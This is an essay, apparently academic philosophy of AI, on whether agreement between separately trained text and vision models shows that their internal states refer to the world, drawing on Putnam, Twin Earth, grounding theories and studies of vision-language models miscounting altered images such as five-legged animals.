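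This is the best evidence so far that human description isn't the only source of agreement between different kinds of data. Different telescopes collected the light for the images and the spectra, and the common cause of both is the galaxy (or dust that the light passed through). But almost all the image models had learned from everyday photographs or text, not from galaxies. It would be odd to say that such a model's states are about redshift just because a researcher can calculate redshift from them. The galaxies may well cause the agreement without the states being about them.

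*Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues, 2026), a later study, shows that the agreement guarantees little. The researchers used 36 models to make 139 comparisons between different observations of the same galaxies. Every comparison showed more agreement about neighbours than chance would predict in at least one layer. The agreement disappeared when the researchers shuffled the galaxies or replaced the embeddings with random numbers. It mostly remained when they removed the effects of brightness, colour and redshift, so it doesn't depend only on these properties. Larger models did not agree more.

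They then fitted a formula to predict redshift from a model's embeddings of one telescope's images and applied it to the model's embeddings of another telescope's images. Within a single set of images, these formulas had an average R² of 0.50. Across telescopes, R² was negative for all 31 models tested, with a median of −1.43. This is a strict test, since R² can be negative even when the predictions rank the galaxies correctly. Still, the models' embeddings matched on which galaxies were alike without encoding redshift the same way for both telescopes.

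Models of molecules, materials and proteins show the influence of all three causes. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models, some of which receive a molecule as a string of letters and symbols and others as the positions of its atoms. These two kinds of model agreed more than text and vision models typically do. Materials models that predicted energy more accurately had representations closer to those of the best model. On familiar kinds of material, however, models resembled each other mainly when they had the same training data. On unfamiliar molecules, nearly all of them did badly but still captured much the same information, and they grouped by architecture. One would expect this if the recipe becomes the main influence when a model has little relevant data.

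The data also depend on people more than they seem to. The string and the atomic positions are two notations for the same molecule, and for the small molecules in this comparison, the string contains most of the important information about its shape. More than half of the models learned from energies and forces that researchers had calculated with density functional theory, an approximate method for calculating how electrons behave. If the method makes a systematic mistake, these models may all learn it. Like the trick licence plate, the calculation is then a nearer common cause that can differ from the real molecule.

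### Dragons and human practice

Text and images also share structure for things that don't exist and so can't have caused it. Ramidi and Scharp point out that the word "dragon" is close to "serpent" and "monster" in English, that the corresponding Portuguese words are also close together, and that pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents and monsters. They add that words such as "if" and "the" have a place in the shared structure without seeming to be about anything in the world, and that words such as "hot" partly describe us. The same lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has been warmed and hot to one that has been cooled.

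They mainly dispute the claim that the shared structure represents reality at its most *fundamental* level, and take no position on whether it represents the world accurately in a more ordinary way. The argument from agreement doesn't depend on the stronger claim, because it is about ordinary things such as dogs, which aren't fundamental. Huh and colleagues' own definition of "reality" is similarly modest.

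But dragons are a problem even for the modest argument. The common cause of dragon pictures and dragon stories is a tradition of drawing and storytelling. If a model's states were about the common cause of the agreement, its dragon state would be about that tradition. Yet a story about a dragon is about a dragon, not about storytelling. Models may agree about galaxies because of something their states aren't about, but the problem with dragons is that the states may be about something that doesn't exist and so can't cause the agreement. A defender could restrict the test to things that exist, but the models' agreement doesn't show which things exist.

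Several researchers conclude that models are converging on a human system rather than on the world. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis*, argue that other kinds of model are moving towards the structure of language. They took each item's nearest neighbours in one model, found *those* items' neighbours in the other, and checked whether this led back to the starting item. It did 57.7% of the time when they began with the language model and 56.6% when they began with the vision model. The difference is small, but it favoured language for all 22 vision models. However, their own simulations show that it can arise just because one model packs its items more tightly. A difference between finished models also doesn't show that either kind is moving towards the other.

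That hypothesis is named after a remark in Ludwig Wittgenstein's early work that language sets the limits of one's world. *Reality and Practice* instead uses his later philosophy, in which the meaning of a word depends on how people use it. Chess, football and solitaire are all games, but they may have no single feature in common, only overlapping similarities. On this reading, categories are useful ways of compressing experience, and human practice connects words with images. The structure that models share reflects that practice at a particular time and will change with it.

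One could test this by comparing models trained on old books and pictures with models trained on recent ones. Many people once classed whales as fish and later as mammals, while whales themselves stayed much the same. If the first group of models puts whales with fish and the second puts them with mammals, human practice must explain the difference. If both put whales with mammals, the world would seem to have more influence than people's classifications.

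A realist can reply that the world constrains human practice. Poisonous mushrooms sicken or kill foragers who treat them as food, and biologists reclassified whales because of facts about whales. Ramidi and Scharp quote Anders Søgaard's similar point that words such as "mountain", "trail" and "camping" occur together because the things themselves occur together on hiking trips. *Reality and Practice* also accepts that practice operates under physical constraints, so neither side denies that the world is among the causes of agreement.

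The reply is right about causes, but a distant cause of a state isn't necessarily what the state is about. A dog's parents help explain how it looks, but a photograph of the dog isn't a photograph of its parents. To support the view that the models' states are about the world rather than human practice, the realist needs agreement that remains after we account for everything people noticed and chose.

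Photographs could provide this more easily than text. Someone who photographs a dog doesn't decide how its fur falls or what is reflected in a puddle behind it, but the camera records these details anyway. A writer usually has to notice a detail before it can appear in the text. But text and vision models agree mainly on broad similarities, and unpaired translation failed on medical scans, where most of the variation is in features that the reports don't mention. The agreement is therefore weakest for the details that people had the least part in choosing, which doesn't help the realist's case.

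## Whether shared structure settles what the states refer to

Suppose text and vision models share a structure because of the world itself, as the realist claims. On this view, both place dogs closer to wolves than to teapots because dogs are more like wolves. This still leaves open whether either model has a state that refers to dogs, because the shared structure consists only of distances, and the same distances could describe many other sets of things.

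### Why structure alone fits too much

In 1927, Bertrand Russell argued that perception reveals only the structure of the physical world, meaning how things are related and not what they are like. The mathematician Max Newman replied a year later that knowing only this structure would tell us almost nothing, because any collection with enough members can have any structure. Russell accepted the objection. Williams notes that the same worry has come up in other debates since.

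A model might have three states, where the distance from dog to wolf is 1, from dog to teapot 5, and from wolf to teapot 6. We can define a relation among the Moon, a spoon and the French Revolution by listing the same numbers: 1 for the Moon and the spoon, 5 for the Moon and the Revolution, and 6 for the spoon and the Revolution. In mathematics, a list like this counts as a relation, so the model's states match these three things perfectly. The claim that *some* relation among *some* things has the model's structure therefore requires only that the world contain at least three things.

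Hilary Putnam's 1981 permutation argument starts with the right referents and shuffles them. Suppose the real differences between dogs, wolves and teapots are exactly as large as the distances between the model's states for them. In the natural match, each state refers to what we would expect, but in the shuffled match the dog state refers to wolves, the wolf state to teapots and the teapot state to dogs.

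| Pair of states | Distance in the model | Real difference, natural match | Real difference, shuffled match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, wolf | 1 | Dogs and wolves: 1 | Wolves and teapots: 6 |
| Dog, teapot | 5 | Dogs and teapots: 5 | Wolves and dogs: 1 |
| Wolf, teapot | 6 | Wolves and teapots: 6 | Teapots and dogs: 5 |

The shuffled match fails if we reinterpret only the things, but Putnam reinterprets the relation as well. Let the "shuffled difference" be 1 between wolves and teapots, 5 between wolves and dogs, and 6 between teapots and dogs. The model fits perfectly again. The sentence "Dogs are more like wolves than like teapots" also stays true, because it now means that wolves have a smaller shuffled difference from teapots than from dogs. Putnam showed that one can reinterpret a whole language in this way without changing which sentences are true. So even if everything a language model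 wrote were true, that wouldn't show which match was correct.

### How irregular structures help

The obvious reply is that shuffled difference is a trick, and only real similarity should count. If we keep real similarity fixed as the relation, the natural match in the table has a total squared error of 0, and the shuffled match has an error of 42. Whether any other match also has an error of 0 depends on how irregular the structure is.

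Suppose the distance between neighbouring compass directions, such as north and east, is 1, and the distance between opposites is 2. Eight of the 24 ways to match four words to the four directions preserve every distance, because rotating the compass or flipping it over doesn't change the distances. If we add "sunrise", which is closest to east, only two of these matches remain, since north and south can still change places. If we also add "polar bear", which is closest to north, only the correct match remains.

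Most real concepts have many such connections, so larger sets should be easier to match. Ramidi and Scharp describe two studies that support this. Roads and Love compared concepts across text, images and audio and found that the correct match stood out more clearly as the number of concepts grew. Aho and colleagues simulated a learner that already knew which pictures went with some words. It had to pair two new words with two new pictures by comparing how similar each was to the known ones. It was right about 80% of the time with 21 known concepts and about 90% with 83, compared with 50% for guessing.

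The reply therefore works fairly well for matching one model with another, as the blind matching experiments also suggest. It works less well when two things are similar to the same other things. In the table, swapping only dogs and wolves gives an error of 2, so a little noise could make the wrong match look best.

### From another model to the world

A program that matches two models receives two lists of items and an instruction to compare distances. The world has no such list, so before matching a model to the world, someone has to decide whether the items are dogs, photographs of dogs or people's ideas of dogs, and what counts as the distance between them. These three sets probably have similar structures, so a model that matches one will roughly match all three.

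Williams warns that a model may match one structure only because it matches another. For example, Abdou and colleagues found that three text models arranged colour words somewhat like CIELAB, a standard map of colour perception. If these models also matched the way surfaces reflect light, that might be only because human colour perception partly matches it too.

The philosopher David Lewis answered Putnam by arguing that reference favours natural properties and relations over contrived ones. That rules out the list for the Moon and the spoon, but it doesn't help much in deciding between dogs and photographs of dogs, because similarity among photographs isn't a contrived relation. So the distality problem remains even if we can dismiss Newman's and Putnam's stranger alternatives.

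Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment from the 1970s shows that even a perfect and unique match between two models can fail to settle what their states refer to. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a different chemical, XYZ, instead of H₂O. In 1750, nobody on either planet could tell the difference. Putnam argued that people on Earth still used "water" to refer to H₂O, while their twins used it to refer to XYZ.

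Suppose engineers on each planet train a text model and a vision model on data that contain no chemistry and are identical on both planets. The embeddings will be identical too, so a translator could connect Earth's text model to Twin Earth's vision model just as well as to Earth's own. Yet if the models' states refer to whatever liquid gave rise to their data, that translator would connect a state about H₂O to a state about XYZ.

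One could reply that the states on both planets are about any clear, drinkable liquid, and so have the same content. This reply is harder to make when the state is about a particular thing. Suppose the data include many pictures and stories of a dog called Rex, and Twin Earth has an identical dog with the same name. A photograph taken on Earth is a photograph of our Rex, even though the other dog looks the same. If a model has a state about a particular dog, its structure can't determine which of the two dogs that is.

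Externalists take cases like these to show that reference depends partly on history outside the speaker's head. Mandelkern and Linzen use externalism to argue that a language model's words may refer. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reply as internalists, who tie meaning to what is inside the mind. An internalist can accept that the models on the two planets have the same contents, but then those contents don't determine which liquid or which dog the states refer to.

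In practice, two planets would never produce identical data by chance, so agreement can still be good evidence that two models have learned about the same things.

### Søgaard's argument from co-occurrence

Anders Søgaard argues that text contains much of the information needed to work out what words refer to. His reason, in the passage about hiking words that Ramidi and Scharp quote, is that words used together tend to refer to things that occur together in our experience. If images record the same patterns, text and vision models should have spaces of similar shape, as Huh and colleagues also argue. One could then match words to pictures by comparing the two shapes, with few example pairs or perhaps none.

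In *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics*, Eichholtz (2023) criticises Søgaard's proposal to make progress on grounding in this way. Grounding here means whatever connects a system's words or internal states to things in the world.

Søgaard's explanation of the shared structure is plausible, but only as a rough rule. People tend to mention what is unusual or useful to say, so "black sheep" is a familiar phrase although most sheep are white. More basically, the argument assumes that words *already* refer to things. It explains how a system could discover what "dog" refers to, given that English speakers use the word for dogs, but not what makes the word, or a state in a model, refer to anything.

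A match between text and vision models connects a word's vector only to a picture's vector. *The Vector Grounding Problem* makes a similar objection to theories that ground words in sensory representations. These theories connect one representation to another, but still have to explain how the second one connects to the world. If the vision model's state is only about patterns of pixels, even a perfect match will connect the word only to those patterns.

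### The octopus and its camera

Søgaard was responding to a thought experiment that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering one islander in place of the other. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus doesn't understand the messages, because it has no way to connect the word "coconut" to coconuts.

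They also expected the octopus to fail if an islander asked for help with something like building a coconut catapult. As *The Vector Grounding Problem* points out, language models often give plausible answers to such questions. But this doesn't settle what the models' states refer to, because a good answer could come from patterns in the signals.

Ramidi and Scharp give the octopus a camera. It takes pictures, builds an embedding space from them, and tries many ways of mapping that space onto the one it has built from the islanders' messages. Once it finds a good mapping, it can translate the word "coconut" into a point in its picture space and produce an image of a coconut, although it has never seen one. Ramidi and Scharp conclude that the octopus could come to know what the islanders' words refer to.

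This might fail in practice because the octopus's pictures would show mostly kelp, crabs and rocks, whereas the islanders write about fires, roofs and fruit. Translation without paired examples worked on everyday photographs and captions but did badly on chest scans, where the reports leave out most of what varies in the images. The islanders' writing could likewise leave out most of what varies in the underwater pictures.

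Even if the method works, Ramidi and Scharp's stated conclusion requires that the octopus know what the vectors in one of its spaces refer to. The mapping then carries reference from one space to the other but doesn't create it. The reference of the word "coconut" also doesn't seem to depend on the picture being right. If the image looked like a bowling ball, the octopus would be badly wrong about what coconuts look like, but someone who had only read about coconuts could make the same mistake and still be thinking about coconuts.

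Ramidi and Scharp's own theory of content, which doesn't rely on the camera, holds that a representation is about something in the world because that thing was involved, "in the right way", in producing it. A dog, for example, helps to cause both a photograph and a description of it and, less directly, the patterns in the models trained on them. Those patterns partly mirror patterns in the world, but the mirroring results from the causal process. The theory also allows for "dragon" and "if", which don't stand for anything in the world but belong to a system of representations that people created in this way.

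This answers the Twin Earth case better than structure alone can, because the two dogs called Rex have different causal histories. But the answer depends mostly on what "in the right way" means. The camera, the photographer and the dog's parents also helped produce the photograph, and the theory needs to explain why the photograph isn't about them. Ramidi and Scharp offer only a sketch, which doesn't yet solve the distality problem.

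### Functions that come from training

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière give a more specific account in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They call the connection between a state and what it represents "referential grounding", and argue that it has two conditions:

1. The state has a causal and informational link to the thing.
2. The state has a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information.

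Language models are connected to the world through the people whose text they learn from. *The Vector Grounding Problem* compares this with what most of us know about enriched uranium. Most people have never been near any, but their thoughts are still about uranium because they learned about it from others who had contact with it. A language model's connection to the world is similar, with one more step.

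The second condition, which resembles Dretske's, is that selection or learning must have kept the state because of the information it carries. In a 2026 follow-up post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say their most straightforward argument that language models meet this condition comes from fine-tuning, the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. Fine-tuning often rewards factual accuracy, among other things, so internal states that help the model give true answers persist because they carry information about the world. When such a state leads to a false answer, it fails to do what training selected it to do, so it misrepresents.

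They argue more tentatively that predicting text could be enough in some areas. There are far more ways to describe a situation than situations, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation. The clearest example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello. Researchers found that its internal states recorded whether each square was empty, held by the current player or held by the opponent. When they changed the state for one square, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board.

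Neither condition involves agreement with another model. Suppose a power surge scrambled a network's connections and, by coincidence, left them identical to those of a trained language model. The network would agree with vision models as well as the trained model does, but its states would have no history of selection, so on this theory they would have no content.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* dismisses traditional worries about whether content is determinate, on the grounds that theories of content are scientific explanations. This seems reasonable for the Moon and the spoon as candidates, since no good explanation of a model's success will involve them. It is less convincing when another candidate would explain the success equally well. People rate a model's answers by what they believe is true. If Poland moved its capital and the raters hadn't heard, they would still reward the answer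 "Warsaw". So the selected states might have the function of tracking what raters believe rather than where the capital is.

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's immediate function, which is to predict the next piece of text, from further functions such as giving true answers. They could therefore say that fine-tuning selects for truth by means of approval, but one could equally say that it selects for approval and that truth is a means of getting it. The same question of which is the means to the other made it hard to apply Neander's theory of the toad to language models.

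### The objection that the history is borrowed

*How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu, 2023) takes this point further. (The journal issue is dated 2023, but the article responds to a 2025 version of the theory.) A frog whose visual system mistakes shadows for flies goes hungry, so the world its states represent also selects those states. A language model is instead kept or changed according to how well its text matches a prediction target or satisfies a human rater. The raters are in contact with the world, so the model's selection history is connected to the world only indirectly, through them.

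Cojocariu also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. The frog's detector is coupled to the fly, because it stops firing if the fly disappears. Real fires are part of the causal ancestry of a language model's states, but putting out a fire doesn't change those states. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars. The settlers soon adapt their use of "outside" to a place where going out without protection is deadly, but the model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text from Mars.

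The Mars example doesn't support the conclusion that the model's states fail to refer. Cojocariu compares the model to a map of Earth that someone has carried to Mars, but such a map is still a map of Earth. It would be a bad guide to Mars because it represents somewhere else. Cojocariu's claim that nobody would say a photograph refers to the cat in it has the same problem. A photograph may not refer in the way a name does, but most people would say it is *of* the cat.

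Live coupling also seems too much to require. Julius Caesar is dead, so our thoughts about him can't change with what he does now, but they are still about him. Cojocariu also argues that reference has to begin with encounters. A child meets cats before learning the word "cat", and the word refers to cats because the child connects it with those encounters. A text-only model has only the words. Taken strictly, this requirement seems to imply that people who have never been near uranium can't think about it. A defender could weaken the requirement by saying that people can learn about uranium from others, but only because they have already encountered some of the other things that words refer to.

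In a 2026 post that doesn't mention Cojocariu, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that depending *entirely* on other people's contact with the world makes language models substantially different from animals. But they don't think this prevents reference, since people also rely on long indirect chains for much of what they know. The remaining dispute is whether a system needs some direct contact with the world before indirect chains can give its states content. Comparing separately trained models can't settle this, because their embeddings could agree equally well whichever side is right.

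The post also raises the possibility that language models have contents that don't correspond to human concepts. A model might track something useful for prediction that people have no word for. Agreement with a vision model would be some evidence against this for broad categories such as dogs and cars, but much weaker evidence when it comes to the finer distinctions on which the models disagree.

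### What each theory makes of agreement

These theories give agreement between separately trained models very different roles.

| What gives a state its content | Role of agreement between separate models | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only its place in a pattern of relations | Constitutes *sameness* of content | Two states with the same place have the same content, but the pattern doesn't determine what they refer to |
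| A resemblance to the world that the system uses (Williams) | Evidence | Two models that resemble the world will often resemble each other, but may not use the resemblance |
| The right causal history (Ramidi and Scharp) | Evidence | A shared cause can explain the agreement, but each model has its own history |
| A link to the world and a function (Coelho Mollo and Millière) | Evidence of the link, but not of the function | Selection acts on each model separately |
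| An organism's own encounters with things (Cojocariu) | Irrelevant | Neither model has had any encounters |

Dretske's and Lloyd's theories don't fit neatly into the table. On both theories, channels that converge within one system can help make its state about a distant thing, but two separate models don't share such a state.

Only the theory in the first row makes agreement between models part of what content is, and it does so by leaving out reference. Restoring reference requires something that connects the pattern to particular things, such as causes or functions, and these can be present whether or not another model shares the pattern.

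For theories that require a system to *use* its states, the best evidence comes from changing the states of a single model. Williams describes the standard example of a structure that a system uses, the place cells in a rat's brain. Each cell is most active in a particular location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to be active together. According to several models of route planning, the rat uses this pattern to find the shortest path to a goal. If the pattern didn't match the rat's surroundings, the rat would take worse routes.

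Suppose someone trained a model on photographs of Othello boards, and it agreed with Othello-GPT about which positions were alike. Their agreement would be good evidence that both carried information about the board, because a written list of moves and a photograph have little else in common. But it wouldn't show that Othello-GPT used the information to choose its moves. Researchers showed that Othello-GPT does use it by changing the model's internal state for a single square, without comparing it to any other model.

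## What changes when a language model is also trained on images

Separately trained text and vision models can agree without either one using the agreement. A vision-language model receives pictures and words together, so a single state might depend on both. Researchers can test this by changing the picture, the question or the state itself. It is harder to establish whether pictures also change what the model's states are about, and the answer depends partly on how the pictures enter the model.

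### Three ways to add images

Contrastive pairing, the method behind CLIP, trains one network on images and another on captions. *The Vector Grounding Problem* explains that training adjusts both networks so that each picture's embedding becomes more similar to that of its own caption and less similar to those of other captions. The embedding of a dog picture moves towards that of "a dog on a beach" and away from that of "a blue teapot". Each network still receives only one kind of data, so changing the picture doesn't change any state of the text network. Only the final similarity score depends on both the picture and the caption.

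The second method attaches an image network to a language model that has already been trained. An adapter, a small set of extra connections, converts the image network's output into vectors that the language model receives in place of words. The model combines these vectors with those from the question, so its later states can depend on both. If the language model is frozen, meaning that its own connections don't change, the adapter has to express each picture in terms that the model already uses for text, as the linear map into GPT-J did. Other designs adjust the language model too. PaLM-E, for example, combines a text-only language model with an image network, and the combined model was trained on sequences with picture vectors inserted among the words.

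Developers can also train one network on text and images from the start. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) calls this early fusion, and uses late fusion for adding images to a finished language model. With early fusion, text and images can both shape the same state throughout training.

Lloyd's conditions require a state that depends on two signals at once, and contrastive pairing doesn't give either network such a state. The other methods allow one but don't guarantee it, because a model could keep what it learns from images and what it learns from text in separate states. In a frozen language model, any function the state had would also come from training on text, because training on images never changed the model's own weights.

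### How pictures might change a state

"Black sheep" is a common phrase, so a text-only model may overestimate how many sheep are black. Further training on photographs could change its sheep state in three ways. The state might become more accurate about the same animals, for instance by reflecting how common white wool is. It might gain visual detail that few people write down, such as how wool parts along a sheep's back. Or its referent might change from how people write about sheep to the sheep themselves.

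Better performance after training on images is evidence that the model has become more accurate and learned new details, but not that its states are about something different. A reader who replaces a poor book about sheep with a good one makes the same two gains while still reading about sheep.

*Symbols and grounding in large language models* suggests looking for measurable differences between text-only models and models with some sensory grounding. It argues that if their representations don't differ, there is little reason to say that grounding matters for the questions at hand, which are about how well language models explain human behaviour. The argument seems right for those questions, but it doesn't extend to reference, because the models on Earth and Twin Earth could have identical representations of different liquids.

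### Comparisons with and without images

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared how people and four models rated about 4,400 words. Some ratings covered qualities such as how exciting or concrete a thing is. Others covered how much people experience it through each sense or by moving each part of the body. GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained on text alone, and GPT-4 and Gemini on text and images.

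As a benchmark, the researchers measured how closely one person's ratings matched another's. In 16 of 28 comparisons on the first kind of rating, they found no evidence that a model matched people less closely than people matched one another. The same was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons on the senses and 2 of 20 on bodily movement, and all six involved GPT-4.

If training on images caused GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5, GPT-4 should have improved most on the ratings most closely connected with sight. Xu and colleagues measured this connection by correlating people's ratings of how strongly they experience a thing by sight with their other ratings of it. The correlation was 0.69 for how easily they can imagine the thing and 0.01 for how strongly they experience it by taste. Across the 18 kinds of rating, the strength of the connection explained 70% of the variance in GPT-4's improvement over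 GPT-3.5 and 26% of the variance in Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

In their commentary *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) welcome the study as a way to separate the contributions of language and the senses. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides its training on images, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the effect of images in models whose training is secret. In one of their own checks, DeepSeek-V3, a later model trained only on text, performed about as well as GPT-4, so better training on text may account for much of the improvement.

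Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, improved such ratings without adding pictures. They started with GPT-4o-mini, which accepts images, but its ratings of visual experience correlated at −0.08 with people's. They trained it further on people's ratings of 2,358 English words and tested it on 1,572 others. RSA between the model's ratings and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings of Dutch words raised the English score to 0.58.

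The ratings convey something about experience, because the people who supplied them have senses. But training on those ratings couldn't have taught GPT-4o-mini how people experience words outside the training set. The model must already have had much of that information, from text or pictures, and failed to express it on the rating scale. When Wu and colleagues trained the model on questions and answers instead of ratings, its ratings improved much less. A low score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks perceptual knowledge.

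Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, made a cleaner comparison using seven pairs of models, each consisting of a text-only model and a vision-language model built from it. Both models received a written description of a scene, such as a dog on a yellow surfboard, and a question such as whether the scene contained any mammals. A model got credit only if it correctly answered this question and four variants about other kinds of thing. The vision-language model did better in six of the seven pairs, although the test contained no pictures.

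Better knowledge of categories doesn't seem to be the reason. When Qin and colleagues asked directly whether a cat is a feline, the two models in most pairs did about equally well. Similarities between concepts were also nearly the same in both, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.99. The models differed in the states that represented whole questions. In the pair examined most closely, the vision-language model separated questions about the right category from questions about a wrong one more clearly. The researchers conclude that the extra training improved how the model used its knowledge and left the knowledge itself largely unchanged.

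The images may not have caused these gains. The extra training also included text, and in one of the two pairs with the clearest gains, only the vision-language model had learned to follow instructions. A better control would give the text-only model the same extra text without the pictures. Qin and colleagues found that the vision-language model was more accurate about categories whose members look alike, with a slope of 0.52, compared with 0.23 for its text-only partner. But the standard errors were 0.19 and 0.17, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

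These studies are evidence about accuracy, detail and the use of knowledge. All the gains they report could occur without any change in what the models' states refer to.

### When picture and expectation conflict

If a model is shown a photograph of an ordinary dog and answers that it has four legs, the answer might come from the photograph or from what people usually write about dogs. If the model would answer "four" 95% of the time in either case, that answer doesn't change the odds between the two explanations. Now suppose the dog in the photograph has five legs. A model that relies on the photograph might answer "five" 90% of the time, and one that relies on what people usually write only 5% of the time, so an answer of "five" would favour the first explanation by 18 to 1. Poland's change of capital was a useful case because it also separated two things that normally go together.

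Vo and colleagues used image generators to add a leg to pictures of 91 animals, producing 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They tested five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which made no mistakes on a sample of unaltered pictures. The models counted the altered animals' legs correctly about 2% of the time. Across seven kinds of picture, including logos with an extra stripe and chessboards with a missing piece, they were right 17% of the time, and 76% of their answers matched prior expectations.

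Newer models do better on a similar test but still make the same kind of mistake. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of normal and altered pictures, such as a rabbit with four ears. Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the normal pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones, and 77% of the wrong answers on altered pictures were the usual number. The majority answer among 25 people was right for 97.5% of the altered pictures.

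Sonnet 5 scored highest on normal pictures, at 96.9%, but only 47.5% on altered ones, behind two models that anyone can download. Accuracy on normal pictures is evidently a poor guide to whether a model is counting. The main test ran with extended reasoning off, and turning it on in four of the models raised their accuracy on altered pictures by an average of 3.8 points, so the main test's scores may understate what the newest systems can do.

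The opposite mistake also occurs. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) tested five fairly small models on pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. The models were usually right about the colour of the strawberry in the picture, but when asked what colour strawberries *usually* are, they often answered "blue".

| What the question asks for | Correct, normal pictures | Correct, altered pictures | Typical mistake |
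|---|---|---|---|
| Number of legs, with one added (Vo and colleagues) | 100% | 2% | The usual number |
| Number of some part (Alzahrani and colleagues) | 92% | 50% | The usual number |
| Usual colour of an object (Lietzow and colleagues) | 92–96% | 18–56% | The colour in the picture |

The type of property may explain the difference. A blue strawberry is blue all over, whereas counting legs requires finding each one and keeping a running total. The results may also differ because the studies tested different models. Either way, it would be wrong to generalize that vision-language models follow pictures or that they follow stored knowledge.

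Lietzow and colleagues also changed the models' internal states. They found the attention heads (parts of the network that move information from one place in the input to another) that most affected the choice between an object's usual colour and its colour in the picture. These were only 2.5% to 4.8% of the heads in each model. Disabling them changed 68% to 96% of the correct answers about the usual colour to the colour in the picture, but changed at most 7.5% of the answers about the picture itself. Copying a state from a run with one question into a run with the other could also switch the answer between "red" and "blue". This is good evidence that the model uses states that combine information from pictures with stored knowledge, which comparing two separate models could not show.

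### What a wrong answer means

A model that answers "four" when asked how many legs a five-legged dog has may still have used the picture. Predictive processing implies that a system should combine a noisy signal with what it expects. Suppose one dog picture in 10,000 shows a fifth leg, and the visual signal gives the wrong count 5% of the time. When the signal indicates five legs, the odds that the dog really has four are still about 500 to 1, so "four" is the sensible answer. The state that produces that answer could be about the dog in the picture even though it is wrong about the number of legs.

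This can't fully justify the models' answers, though. In one version of their test, Alzahrani and colleagues warned the models that some images were altered and told them to count only what they saw. If the warning raised the expected share of five-legged dogs to just one in ten, "five" would be about twice as likely to be right as "four". But average accuracy rose only from 49.5% to 53.8%. Vo and colleagues similarly found that showing models examples of five-legged pumas didn't help.

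The visual information is often present inside the model. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the states of the models' image networks, and it got the leg counts right 95% of the time. Alzahrani and colleagues found that models paid less attention to the parts they had to count when they gave the usual number, and that increasing this attention reduced mistakes. So a state early in the network may reflect what is in the picture even when the model gives the answer it expects. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tests whether enlarging or outlining the relevant part helps, and warns that a model may have the evidence without using it to revise its answer.

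The expectation could also come from images, since nearly all photographs of dogs show four legs or fewer. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference in *CounterCount*, which suggests that recognising the animal in the picture was enough to trigger the mistake. Vo and colleagues also invented grids of dots and tally marks in which one cell broke the pattern. The models could not have learned from text what that cell should contain, but more than half of their wrong counts for it matched the surrounding pattern.

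A correct answer is easier to interpret. The five-legged puma came from an image generator, so the picture doesn't show a real animal. The answer "five" shows that the model followed the picture instead of the usual fact that pumas have four legs. But it doesn't show whether the model's state is about an animal's legs or about five leg-shaped regions of the image, which is the distality problem for vision.

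### Whether images supply the missing link

*Language writ large* argues that people connect words to things through sensorimotor grounding, which language models completely lack. Stevan Harnad gave a well-known argument for a similar view in 1990. He imagined someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more unfamiliar characters. Putting a picture of a horse beside the word for "horse" seems to solve this problem.

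One reply is that pixels are proximal inputs too, so images only give the model a second set of signals. *The Vector Grounding Problem* illustrates this with an imaginary brain implant that records everything a person senses and does from birth. A model learns to predict what comes next in recordings from millions of people. Its data would be far richer than any existing vision-language model's, but it would still learn from recordings of other people's contact with the world, as a text-only model does. It would differ from a text-only model in how much information about the world its data contain.

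The reply proves less than it may seem, because a brain also receives only signals. If receiving only signals prevented a system from representing dogs, people couldn't represent them either. It does show that adding images isn't enough by itself, but they might still help.

On Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, whether a model's state refers to something depends on whether training gave it the function of carrying information about the world. They argue that CLIP is a worse candidate for reference than a text-only chatbot, because nothing in contrastive training rewards accuracy about the world. Even a robot body may not help, as in a project called SayCan, where a language model breaks "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot, but the robot's successes and failures never change the language model. Coelho Mollo and Millière are more confident about a simulated agent that learned the names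 of new objects, such as a "dax", and received rewards for picking up the right one. They say its states refer to things in its virtual world.

Their verdict on CLIP seems too harsh, because they allow that Othello-GPT's states may have the function of tracking the board, which helps the model predict moves. Keeping track of dogs likewise helps CLIP match pictures of dogs with captions about them. The function of CLIP's states might only be to track what a photograph shows, but that is still more than tracking a pattern of pixels.

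Text also carries causal information about dogs, through the people who write about them. But if a five-legged dog runs past and all the witnesses assume it has four legs, they won't mention the fifth in their reports, while a photograph would show it. Images can therefore show where the world differs from people's beliefs about it in cases where text can't. This is the best reason to think that training on images could change what a state refers to.

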